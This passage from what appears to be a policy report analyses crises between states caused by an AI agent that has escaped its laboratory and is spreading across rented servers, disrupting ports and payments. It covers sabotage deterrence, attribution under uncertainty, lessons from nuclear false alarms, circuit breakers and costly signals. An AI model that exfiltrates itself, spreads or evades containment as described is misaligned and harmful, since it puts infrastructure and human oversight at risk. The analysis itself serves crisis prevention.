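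Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is more practical than this suggests. Developers could not easily move their huge data centers underground, many laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They also say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A rival that hardens its data centers has less to spend on research, and if it presses on despite repeated warnings, it reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no power would dare try for a monopoly.

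Sabotage could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Rehman warns that feeding false data to an advanced AI system may damage the safeguards that keep its behavior in line with its operators' wishes. A government that tampers with a rival's training run to weaken the model might instead leave it capable and harder to control.

### Retaliation and attribution

A state that attacks another's data centers must expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of warning to show that vague threats deter. If such a warning deters an attack on the power grid, it should also deter an attack on the power supply of an American AI project.

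Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI lacks four of them: clear red lines, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are doubtful, namely that the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, that retaliation would succeed, and that the weapons would stay under control.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a project is complete, rather than retaliation after an attack as in MAD, so it does not need forces that can survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM also does not need attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who was responsible. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and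 expect international norms to change accordingly, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Their answer deals with the victim's ability to retaliate as a condition for MAIM, but it does not remove the attacker's fear of retaliation, which is part of *c*. Secrecy also conflicts with their idea that early sabotage sends a message. If A does not know who damaged its training run, it cannot know whose red line it crossed. It may not even know that anyone attacked, since training runs also fail by accident. In a tense period, A might blame B for an ordinary fault.

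In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. They also imply about a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, and he notes that the last two steps are connected because China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response.

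### Does vulnerability keep the peace?

MAIM works only if AI projects remain easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr objects that this reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM depends on each side being ready to carry one out. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

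In the first-strike game, B's threat to attack A's project is credible only if the cost *c* of attacking is low, but a crisis is stable only if *c* is high. A low *c* discourages A from racing and also tempts B to strike when something goes wrong.

Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM could choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects. But criminals and third states could use the same openings to steal model weights, which could itself start a crisis.

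Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other closely, keep pace, and make their infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, together with defenses against a rival's AI-enabled forces. In the game, resilience reduces *L* because an attack does less harm to a state that waits. If *L* falls from 100 to 70 and the other starting numbers stay the same, a government should wait unless *p* exceeds 2/3.

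The case for acting first depends heavily on how suddenly AI progress could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If he is right, resilience provides enough time. If recursive self-improvement produced a decisive lead within months, a well-protected project could frighten rivals the most, because they could no longer stop it with a small attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects can withstand cyberattacks, deterrence has to rely on threats of missile strikes and becomes less stable. Hardening a project therefore makes small attacks less tempting but may leave rivals with only large ones as an option.

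### Fear of success and fear of lost control

A government may fear that a rival's AI project will succeed or that it will get out of control. Under MAIM, both fears are reasons for sabotage. Together they strengthen the case for a strike, but they call for different reassurance, and easing one can make the other worse.

Consider State B before any model has escaped. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that A will use its project to dominate B, at a loss of 100, and a 5 percent chance that A will lose control of the system, at a loss of 300. These figures are illustrative. The expected loss from waiting is

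*w* = 0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 300 = 25.

If a strike would end both dangers at a loss of 20, B prefers to strike even if it is sure that A has no plans to attack. Suppose A then invites B's experts to watch its laboratory shut the system down and restart it safely. If the demonstration persuades B to lower its estimate of the chance of lost control to 1 percent, *w* falls to 13, and B would strike only if it feared an attack by A. But the visit may also show the experts how close the project is to success. If B also doubles its estimate of the first danger to 20 percent, *w* rises to 23, and striking is again the better choice.

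| What A does | B's fear that A will succeed | B's fear that A will lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Promises never to use the system against B | Falls a little, if B believes it | No change |
| Shows that it can shut the system down | May rise | Falls |
| Shares the technology so that B can keep up | Falls | May rise, since two projects can now fail |
| Hardens its data centers | Rises | May rise, since B could not step in |
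| Pauses the project under inspection | Falls | Falls |

A state's promises do little to ease its rivals' fear of its success, because a state with overwhelming power could break its promises without consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot bind itself in advance. Delaney mentions a possible solution in which the United States builds into its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and requires those models to block any attempt to create a model without the rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a limit. Even if it did, Beijing would need a way to check that the models contained the rule and obeyed it.

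Fear that A will lose control of its system should be easier to reduce than fear that A will succeed, because A doesn't want its system to escape either. A gives up little by explaining how it tests the system or by accepting help with an accident. To reduce the fear that it will succeed, A has to give up some of the advantage it was racing for.

Once the model has escaped, as in the running case, MAIM offers B little help. It targets projects in known data centers, and attacking A's laboratory would not stop copies running on rented servers. The attack could also destroy the logs and tie up the engineers who know the model best. A can help most by disconnecting the servers on its own territory and giving B its records. A should be careful about offering the more natural reassurance that its laboratory has its models firmly under control, because if B believes that, the most likely remaining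 explanation is that A ordered the attack that started the crisis.

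## Deciding under uncertain attribution and time pressure

The first-strike game takes B's estimate of the danger as given. In a crisis, officials must form that estimate from incomplete evidence, and they tend to make certain kinds of mistakes. A modeler should include these mistakes before adding a deadline, because extra time helps a government little if it misreads the evidence it gathers.

### Seeing a plan where there is none

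In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) used diplomatic history and psychology experiments to explain how governments misjudge each other's intentions. He argued that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognize playing cards whose suits had the wrong color, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once a subject had partly confirmed a first guess, further evidence seldom changed it.

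He also proposed that governments tend to overestimate how hostile other states are and how centralized and coordinated their behavior is. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own representatives were obeying instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy.

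An AI malfunction could easily look like official policy too. Copies of the same model would probably use similar methods against every company in B, which would suggest central planning. If A's foreign ministry denied everything while its laboratory was reporting missing weights, B might see a cover-up when the ministry just hadn't heard about the laboratory's report. Analysts' training could make this worse. In another experiment that Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in a set of pictures than beginners did. B's analysts have spent their careers looking for foreign intelligence services, so they may well blame one for what the AI did.

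Jervis (1988) observed in a later article, *War and Misperception*, that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than its situation. B would therefore be quicker to conclude that it had underestimated A's hostility than that it had overestimated A's control over its own technology. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, an essay collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

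These are hypotheses based on selected historical cases and on experiments with individuals, not governments. Suspicion is not always a mistake, since trusting an attacker may do more harm than an unnecessary quarrel. Nor were the people who turned out to be right more open-minded than those who were wrong. Jervis points out that Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own beliefs about Hitler much as Chamberlain did. It is more useful to separate what B believed beforehand from what each new piece of evidence adds than to ask how open-minded B was.

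### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the chance of each explanation in light of evidence. B starts with a prior, the chance it gives each explanation before seeing the evidence. It then estimates a likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. To get the revised chances, B multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

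Suppose B starts with a chance of 0.5 for an attack by A, 0.2 for use by a third party and 0.3 for an uncontrolled agent. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Investigators then discover that the intruder ignored valuable secrets. It passed over designs and contracts that a spy would have copied, and took only passwords and computing power. B estimates the likelihood of this behavior at 0.1 for an attack by A, 0.3 for a third party and 0.6 for an uncontrolled agent. The products add up to

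0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.29,

so the revised chance of an uncontrolled agent is 0.18 / 0.29, or about 0.62.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Revised chance | Likelihood if A could fake it | Revised chance if A could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Use by a third party | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Uncontrolled agent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

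The last two columns show the case where A could have told its system to ignore the secrets so that an attack would look like an accident. B then raises the likelihood of the discovery under an attack by A to 0.4, so the discovery hardly counts in A's favor.

This difference could decide what B does. In the starting case of the first-strike game, a government strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 1/3. If B thinks A will certainly attack again if it ordered the first attack, and won't otherwise, then B waits when its probability that A ordered the first attack is 0.17 and strikes when it is 0.45. B's experts therefore only need to agree on whether the chance that A, having ordered an attack, would have its system ignore the secrets is above or below about 0.24, the point at which B's choice changes.

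Misperception can enter the calculation in several places, including the prior. A very suspicious government might start with a prior of 0.8 for an attack by A and 0.1 for each of the other explanations. With the original likelihoods, it would still end at 0.47 for an attack, against 0.35 for an uncontrolled agent. This is an honest disagreement about the prior, which more evidence could resolve.

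Officials make a worse mistake if they change the likelihood after seeing the evidence. An official who is sure of A's guilt may say that a clever attacker would ignore the secrets, and put the likelihood of that at 0.9. The chance of an attack then rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so evidence that should have cleared A counts against it. Analysts can guard against this by writing down their likelihoods before they look at the evidence.

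B could also become too confident that A is innocent. If the intruder ignored secrets at three companies, an analyst might apply the same likelihoods three times and conclude that the chance of an attack by A is below 1 percent. But copies of one model would tend to behave alike at all three companies, whether or not they were following one deceptive order, so the second and third companies add little evidence. An analyst using Bayes' rule also assigns no probability to an explanation that nobody has listed, and Hugging Face's first disclosure left out the true explanation.

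### When waiting stops paying

More time usually improves attribution, but it also lets the agent spread. An agent that starts with ten servers and doubles their number every day has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 servers after ten days. B should wait another day only if the expected benefit of better evidence outweighs the harm from the delay.

To find the point at which waiting stops paying, let *q* be the chance that B would choose the wrong response if it decided today, and *M* the loss from choosing wrongly. B should wait another day as long as

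(*q* today − *q* tomorrow) × *M* > cost of one more day.

Suppose *q* starts at 0.4 and the investigators remove a fifth of the remaining doubt each day. A wrong response costs $10 billion. The outages cost $200 million a day until B responds, as in the running case, and each server the agent holds at that point adds $1 million in damage and cleanup. The table gives expected losses in millions of dollars. All these figures are illustrative. The servers are separate from the 40 that B wiped in the earlier episode.

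| Decision on day | Servers | *q* | Loss from a wrong response | Loss from delay and spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.40 | 4,000 | 10 | 4,010 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.26 | 2,560 | 440 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.16 | 1,638 | 960 | 2,598 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.13 | 1,311 | 1,320 | 2,631 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 0.08 | 839 | 2,680 | 3,519 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 0.04 | 429 | 12,240 | 12,669 |

Waiting past day 4 would cost more than it saves, because a fifth day would reduce the expected loss from a wrong response by $328 million but cost $360 million.

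The best day for B to decide depends mostly on how fast the agent spreads. B should decide on day 2 if the agent doubles twice a day, and on day 7 if it does not spread at all. Raising the cost of a wrong response tenfold, to $100 billion, moves the best day only from 4 to 8, because by then the agent is already widespread and doubles every day. If better investigators removed two-fifths of the doubt each day, B should still decide on day 4, but its expected loss would fall from about $2.6 billion to $1.5 billion.

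Real evidence arrives less smoothly than the calculation assumes. Investigators may learn nothing for a week and then find a server name that settles the attribution. If B expects A's laboratory logs on day 6, it may be right to wait for them, even through a day or two when waiting would otherwise not be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that B makes a single decision, but B could take some steps immediately and leave others for later.

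### What B can do before it knows

Better attribution is worth waiting for only if it could change what B does. Some measures make sense under all three explanations, so B can take them in the first hours.

| Measure by B | If A ordered the attack | If a third party is responsible | If the agent is uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate infected machines at home and restore services from backups | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage and the spread |
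| Copy disks and logs before wiping anything | Preserves proof against A | May lead to the thief | May show that nobody was in command |
| Ask third countries to disconnect the servers they host | Takes some of A's tools away | Takes some of the thief's tools away | Removes copies |
| Disable servers in A without permission | May stop part of the attack | Gives A a reason to retaliate | Removes copies but angers the state best placed to help |
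| Retaliate against A | May deter another attack | Does what the third party may want | Punishes a government that needs to cooperate |

The first three measures are sensible in every column, but they have drawbacks. Isolating machines may close a port that was half working, and a request to a third country may leak. Whether the last two make sense depends on attribution. Asking A itself to disconnect servers falls in between, since it could warn an attacker but is probably the fastest way to stop an uncontrolled agent.

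The early measures also reduce the losses from delaying the rest. Suppose they halve the losses from the outages and stop the agent from spreading. If we ignore the cost of the measures themselves, the best day for B's main decision moves from day 4 to day 10, and B's total expected loss falls to about $1.4 billion. A crisis model in which B can only retaliate or do nothing leaves out these early measures, which may be B's most valuable options.

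### Three clocks

The agent, the investigators and the governments work at different speeds, so a designer can give each its own clock. The figures are again illustrative.

| Clock | What it measures | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Time to double its servers | One day | Freezing stolen accounts, disconnecting servers |
| The investigators' | Time to halve the chance of a wrong response | About three days | A's logs, evidence from third countries |
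| The governments' | Time until leaders believe they must act | Two days | Restoring payments, avoiding public deadlines |

In this example, the agent doubles three times while the investigators halve the doubt once. Real investigations can be slower. The companies in the July 2026 incident took about nine days after the intrusion to attribute it, even though they cooperated.

Governments create some of the time pressure themselves. If B's prime minister promises a response within two days, B has to act on day 2 instead of day 4, which raises its expected loss by about $400 million in the example above. The promise may calm the public, but it doesn't speed up the investigation.

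However, a government can sometimes decide how to respond before investigators finish. On November 9, 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD was confident after eight minutes that no attack was under way. Finding the cause took far longer. In a letter to the Air Force's chief of staff, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. But officials only needed to know that no missiles were coming to decide against retaliation. B may likewise be able to find out whether another attack is imminent long before it knows who was behind the first.

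### Why people doubted nuclear warnings

Officials facing a nuclear warning had minutes, not days. Several false alarms show what gave them time to check and reason to doubt.

| Date | What operators saw | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A full-scale Soviet missile attack | Test data on live US displays |
| June 3, 1980 | Two Soviet missiles, then 200, then other numbers | A faulty chip at NORAD |
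| September 26, 1983 | Five American missiles | Probably sunlight reflecting off clouds |
| January 25, 1995 | One missile, apparently from a US submarine | A Norwegian research rocket |

The American missile warning system used two kinds of sensors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor while radars tracked the missile itself, so one natural phenomenon was unlikely to fool both. The command posts first had reason to doubt the June 1980 attack warning because no sensor had detected a launch. The numbers on the displays also followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. A faulty chip was inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros.

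The false data of 1979 were more convincing because they came from a simulation of a large Soviet attack. The title of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that the display itself gave no reason for doubt. In such a case, a second source of evidence is essential. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980.

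In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a missile warning before a second source could settle whether it was real. Chatham House, a British think tank, recounts that the satellite system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. Petrov found this suspicious because he knew the system was new and faulty. He had no confirmation from radar, and bad weather ruled out a visual check. He thought the odds were "50/50" and reported a false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress another of his reasons, that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. They add that the next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the missile fields from a different angle.

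Petrov interpreted the warning in light of what he already believed an attack would look like, as Jervis says people do. He was right, but the same belief would have misled him if the United States had planned a small surprise strike on Soviet command posts.

His decision was also not the last safeguard, although Petrov later told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that nobody could have corrected a mistake of his. The warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and Chatham House notes that Soviet forces were probably meant to launch once an attack was under way, not on a warning alone. Waiting for stronger evidence was therefore part of the plan. The United States had recently added an option to launch quickly. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, argued in 1979 against launching missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough",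 according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). That October, a false report of a missile off the Oregon coast made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

In the 1995 case, Norway had sent its neighbors a letter a month before the launch, but the information apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. The rocket looked like an American Trident missile. Although there was only one, the Russians considered that it might be meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. They soon saw that it was heading away from Russia. Fairly good relations with the West probably also helped prevent escalation.

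Accounts disagree about how dangerous this rocket launch was. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, relays reports that President Yeltsin had ten minutes to choose a response. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a former CIA official calls it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger 3 out of 10 and doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. Podvig's view is more convincing because he explains that the Russian system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile.

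B could look for similar reasons to doubt. A hosting company's payment records could be a useful check on the network logs, whereas a second analysis of the same logs would not be independent of the first. B could also consider how A would behave if it had attacked deliberately. A government that shuts down its rival's ports would normally make a demand, or at least prepare its own forces for the response. If A has done neither, this counts against a deliberate attack, though less strongly than in Petrov's case. Armies had planned missile attacks for decades, but no state has yet openly used an AI system in this way, so B's experts would partly be guessing.

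### Authority delegated in advance

If the agent can act faster than governments can, leaders may want to authorize some responses beforehand. The American alert of June 3, 1980, shows the benefits and problems of doing so. The duty controller at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bomber force, could order crews to their aircraft without asking anyone. He did so about two minutes after the first false reading, and the crews started their engines. This might have saved the bombers in a real attack, and the crews could switch the engines off again when the alarm turned out to be false.

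An alert can be hard to stop. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, finds no good explanation for why the episode lasted more than half an hour.

During a false alarm in June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though the command posts had already concluded that the data were false. Three days later, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little, because people under pressure follow their checklists, and these checklists didn't cover a display that nobody trusted.

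Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. In 1985, witnesses from GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, told a committee that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because moving forces falls far short of launching missiles but may still alarm the other side. After the 1979 alarm, in which ten American fighters took off, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter of "a tremendous danger". In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and begin one of their own. The National Security Archive reports that an official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

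SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. SAC later changed this rule so that in most cases he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. He kept his authority to act quickly, but a single faulty message was no longer enough to trigger an alert.

The Soviet Union went much further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear explosions had occurred and the leadership could not be reached, a few officers in a bunker could start the launch of the country's missiles. This reduced the pressure on leaders to decide before they died, but nobody could have taken the launch back.

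In the running case, B could reasonably let its cyber agency disconnect infected networks at home for six hours (an illustrative limit), after which a minister would have to renew the order. Standing authority to disable servers in A would be much riskier. It might save most of a day, but A would probably assume that B's leaders had ordered the operation, because governments tend to see each other as more centralized than they are. B could announce the delegation in advance to avoid this, but attackers would then also learn what triggers a response.

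### Circuit breakers

An automatic circuit breaker doesn't need even a duty officer to trigger it. Stock exchanges provide the main precedent. The New York Stock Exchange introduced trading halts after the crash of 1987, and US markets added halts for individual stocks after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when interacting trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 percent within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a similar mechanism for military AI, in which governments would agree on a measure of escalation. If that measure rose too fast, AI systems on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action but continue reconnaissance.

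The proposal describes its main difficulties. An exchange can halt all traders at once, but no central authority can halt hostile states. An aggressor might also achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold that triggers a halt. A trader loses little when all the others must stop too, whereas a state that pauses alone may fear that its rival will use the time.

Breakers on a country's own networks avoid the problem of central control, but they can still trip in error. Suppose a serious AI incident begins on one day in 1,000. A detector catches 95 percent of such incidents and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days (illustrative figures). Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

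(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

About ten out of eleven alarms would be false. If the breaker trips only when two independent detectors agree, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 90 percent, but the breaker then misses nearly 10 percent of real incidents. Independence matters here as much as it did for satellites and radars, because two detectors that rely on the same model or data stream may fail together.

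Even a correct halt can look hostile from abroad. If A's breaker automatically shut down the data centers running the escaped copies, B's investigators would see the servers go offline while they were tracing them, and might think A was hiding the evidence. A could make this less likely by automatically copying logs before a shutdown and explaining in advance how the breaker works. A third party that knew what triggers a breaker could also trip it on purpose, using B's own safety measures to shut down the payment network it wanted to attack.

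## Signaling that an incident was an accident

At hour 24 of the running case, A's foreign ministry could truthfully tell B that A's leaders did not order the attack on B's ports. B would have little reason to believe this, because a guilty government would say the same thing. The statement is about equally likely whether or not A's leaders ordered the attack, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes B's estimate of the probability that they did.

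Saying "It was the AI" also leaves open who sent the system and what they intended. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate findings, none of which settles the others. Even if A proved that the agent is its laboratory's model, B could still suspect that a ministry sent it. The claim could also be only partly true. An article in the law and policy journal Just Security warns that governments could lose control of agents they use in their own cyber operations. If A had sent the agent to spy on B's ports and it had stopped the cranes instead, the stoppage would be an accident but the intrusion would be deliberate.

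### What makes a signal believable

A therefore needs a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to send one. Leaders sink costs when they take a costly step up front, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will face only if they break their word, such as the anger of voters at home. The paper is about states that want to show they will fight, but the same logic applies to A, which wants to show that it has not attacked.

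A signal separates innocent senders from guilty ones if an innocent sender would be better off sending it and being believed, but a guilty sender would be worse off even if believed. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 50 to A whether A is innocent or guilty.

| Sender | Cost of the signal | Gain if B believes it | Sends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent A | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 | Yes |
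| Guilty A | 80 | 50 − 80 = −30 | No |
| Guilty A, if its cost falls to 40 | 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 | Yes |

If the signal costs an innocent A 20 and a guilty A 80, only an innocent A sends it, so B can believe it. If the cost to a guilty A falls to 40, a guilty A would also gain by sending it, and B can no longer take it as proof of innocence. The signal also fails if being believed is worth more to a guilty A than the signal costs, for example if being believed is worth 90 and the signal costs 80.

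A signal may still have some value even if a guilty state would gain by sending it and being believed. Suppose B starts with a 50 percent chance that A ordered the attack and strikes if the chance is above 1/3, as in the earlier examples. If every guilty government sent the signal, B would learn nothing and strike anyway, so the guilty would lose 40 and gain nothing. In the stable outcome, an innocent A always sends the signal, a guilty A sends it half the time, and B accepts it four times in five. After seeing the signal, B puts the chance of guilt at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3, so striking and waiting are equally good for B. A guilty A expects 0.8 × 50 − 40 = 0 from signaling, so it does equally well whether or not it signals. An innocent A still gains 20 on average, but B strikes it one time in five.

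A public pledge is one possible source of such losses. Suppose A's head of government promises to open the agencies' records and would suffer a loss of office and reputation valued at 200 if they revealed an order to attack. If A is guilty and investigators have a 40 percent chance of finding the order, the expected loss is 80. If A is innocent, there might still be a 10 percent chance of losing the 200, because investigators could find a rogue official or misread a document, so the expected loss is 20. The pledge's credibility depends on the investigation as much as on the promise. If guilty officials can delete enough records to halve the chance of discovery, the expected loss for a guilty A falls to 40 and the pledge stops working.

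In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, though this raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not always fit real cases. A public pledge also makes it hard for A to change its explanation, which it may need to do, as Anthropic had to within months of explaining its own incidents. A's leaders should therefore promise to open the records, since they control whether that happens, and avoid guaranteeing what investigators will find.

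*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender pays reducible costs at once but can offset them later by keeping its word. For example, A could deposit $2 billion with a neutral bank and get it back after handing over the laboratory's complete logs. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. A deposit is therefore attractive if independent experts can tell whether the logs are complete. The experiments do not show how a government under attack would react.

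### What State A can do

The times in this table are illustrative and start when A knows that the weights are missing.

| Signal | What it can prove | What it exposes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down its own data centers | A will pay a price to stop the agent | Which facilities A can spare | Hours |
| Hand over technical indicators | Which model is attacking, and where some copies are | The model's methods and the laboratory's weak points | Hours |
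| Admit inspectors | How the model left, if the records are intact | The most: staff, security and possibly research | Days to weeks |
| Help restore B's systems | A does not want the damage to last | A's repair tools and its knowledge of B's networks | Days |
| Ask for joint containment | A will let B help to destroy the copies | The hosting companies' systems and A's response methods | Hours to days |

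Shutting down data centers is the most visible signal, but it may prove little about who gave the orders. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face case the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so a shutdown there could stop them. In the running case, copies in three other countries would keep attacking after A shut down every machine on its own territory, so if A had ordered the attack, it would be giving up much less than it appeared to. B might conclude that A had lost control, or that A had moved its weapon abroad before making a show of restraint.

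Technical indicators are probably the best first signal. They include network addresses, stolen account names and a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that lets B recognize the file without receiving it). *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains that investigators can trace an escaped agent's lineage early on, but that this becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. The indicators are most credible as a signal if they lead B to servers it has not yet found, since a guilty A would lose working parts of its operation by sharing them. A guilty A would lose almost nothing by confirming what B already knows. Even a complete list would not rule out a thief running the same model.

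Inspectors in A could look for evidence of an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI has no comparable test, so the inspectors in A would have to rely on logs and interviews, and A could have altered the logs or coached the staff. Records held by hosting companies in other countries would be a useful check. The inspectors would also need access to A's intelligence agencies, because a laboratory's files might not contain a secret order.

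A can limit what inspectors see by showing them the record of the escape but not the weights or the training methods. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) similarly notes that rivals can cooperate on safety research while protecting their research on performance, because the two are partly separate. A would inevitably lose some secrecy, however.

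An offer to help with repairs signals an accident most convincingly if a deliberate attacker would have wanted the damage to last. If A attacked deliberately and only wanted to close the ports for a week, it could offer help on day 8 and lose nothing. B may also refuse to let A's engineers into its networks, but A could instead send replacement equipment, money or repair software that B can examine first. A should express regret and offer help without describing the agent's actions as its own, because under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, private conduct becomes a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it.

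Joint containment is harder to fake if B chooses which servers to disconnect and keeps copies of the disks. If A had attacked deliberately, it would be helping B destroy the weapon and collect evidence of the attack. A's consent also makes B's actions on A's territory lawful, as long as B stays within the limits of that consent.

An innocent A has good reason to accept these risks because it wants the agent stopped. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A can also combine signals. Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent A would lose 10 by signaling with indicators and a guilty A would lose 30, while with joint containment they would lose 15 and 40. If the prize is 50, a guilty A would still gain by sending either signal alone. If B insists on both,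 the innocent A loses 25 and the guilty A loses 70, so the signals again separate them because only the innocent A would gain by sending both.

### How State B can show that it is containing the agent

B has the reverse problem when it disables servers on A's soil, because A could interpret the operation as either containment or an attack. In the earlier episode, A held back only if it estimated the probability of genuine containment to be at least two-thirds, and its initial estimate was one-half.

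Suppose B gives A a list of the 40 servers as the operation begins, together with copies of their disks soon afterwards. A thinks that a government trying to contain the agent would do this 80 percent of the time, but an attacker only 20 percent of the time, because the disks could reveal its tools and its way in. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

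The expected severity falls from 50 to 32 (80 − 60 × 0.8), which is below the level at which A retaliates. These figures are illustrative too.

B may fear that even a short warning would let the agent escape. In that case, B could give a neutral state a sealed list of targets before the operation, to be opened afterwards. The list would be evidence that B had planned to hit only those servers, although B could have had a second list. B can strengthen the signal by disconnecting machines without wiping them, setting an end date for the operation and paying for the hospital's losses.

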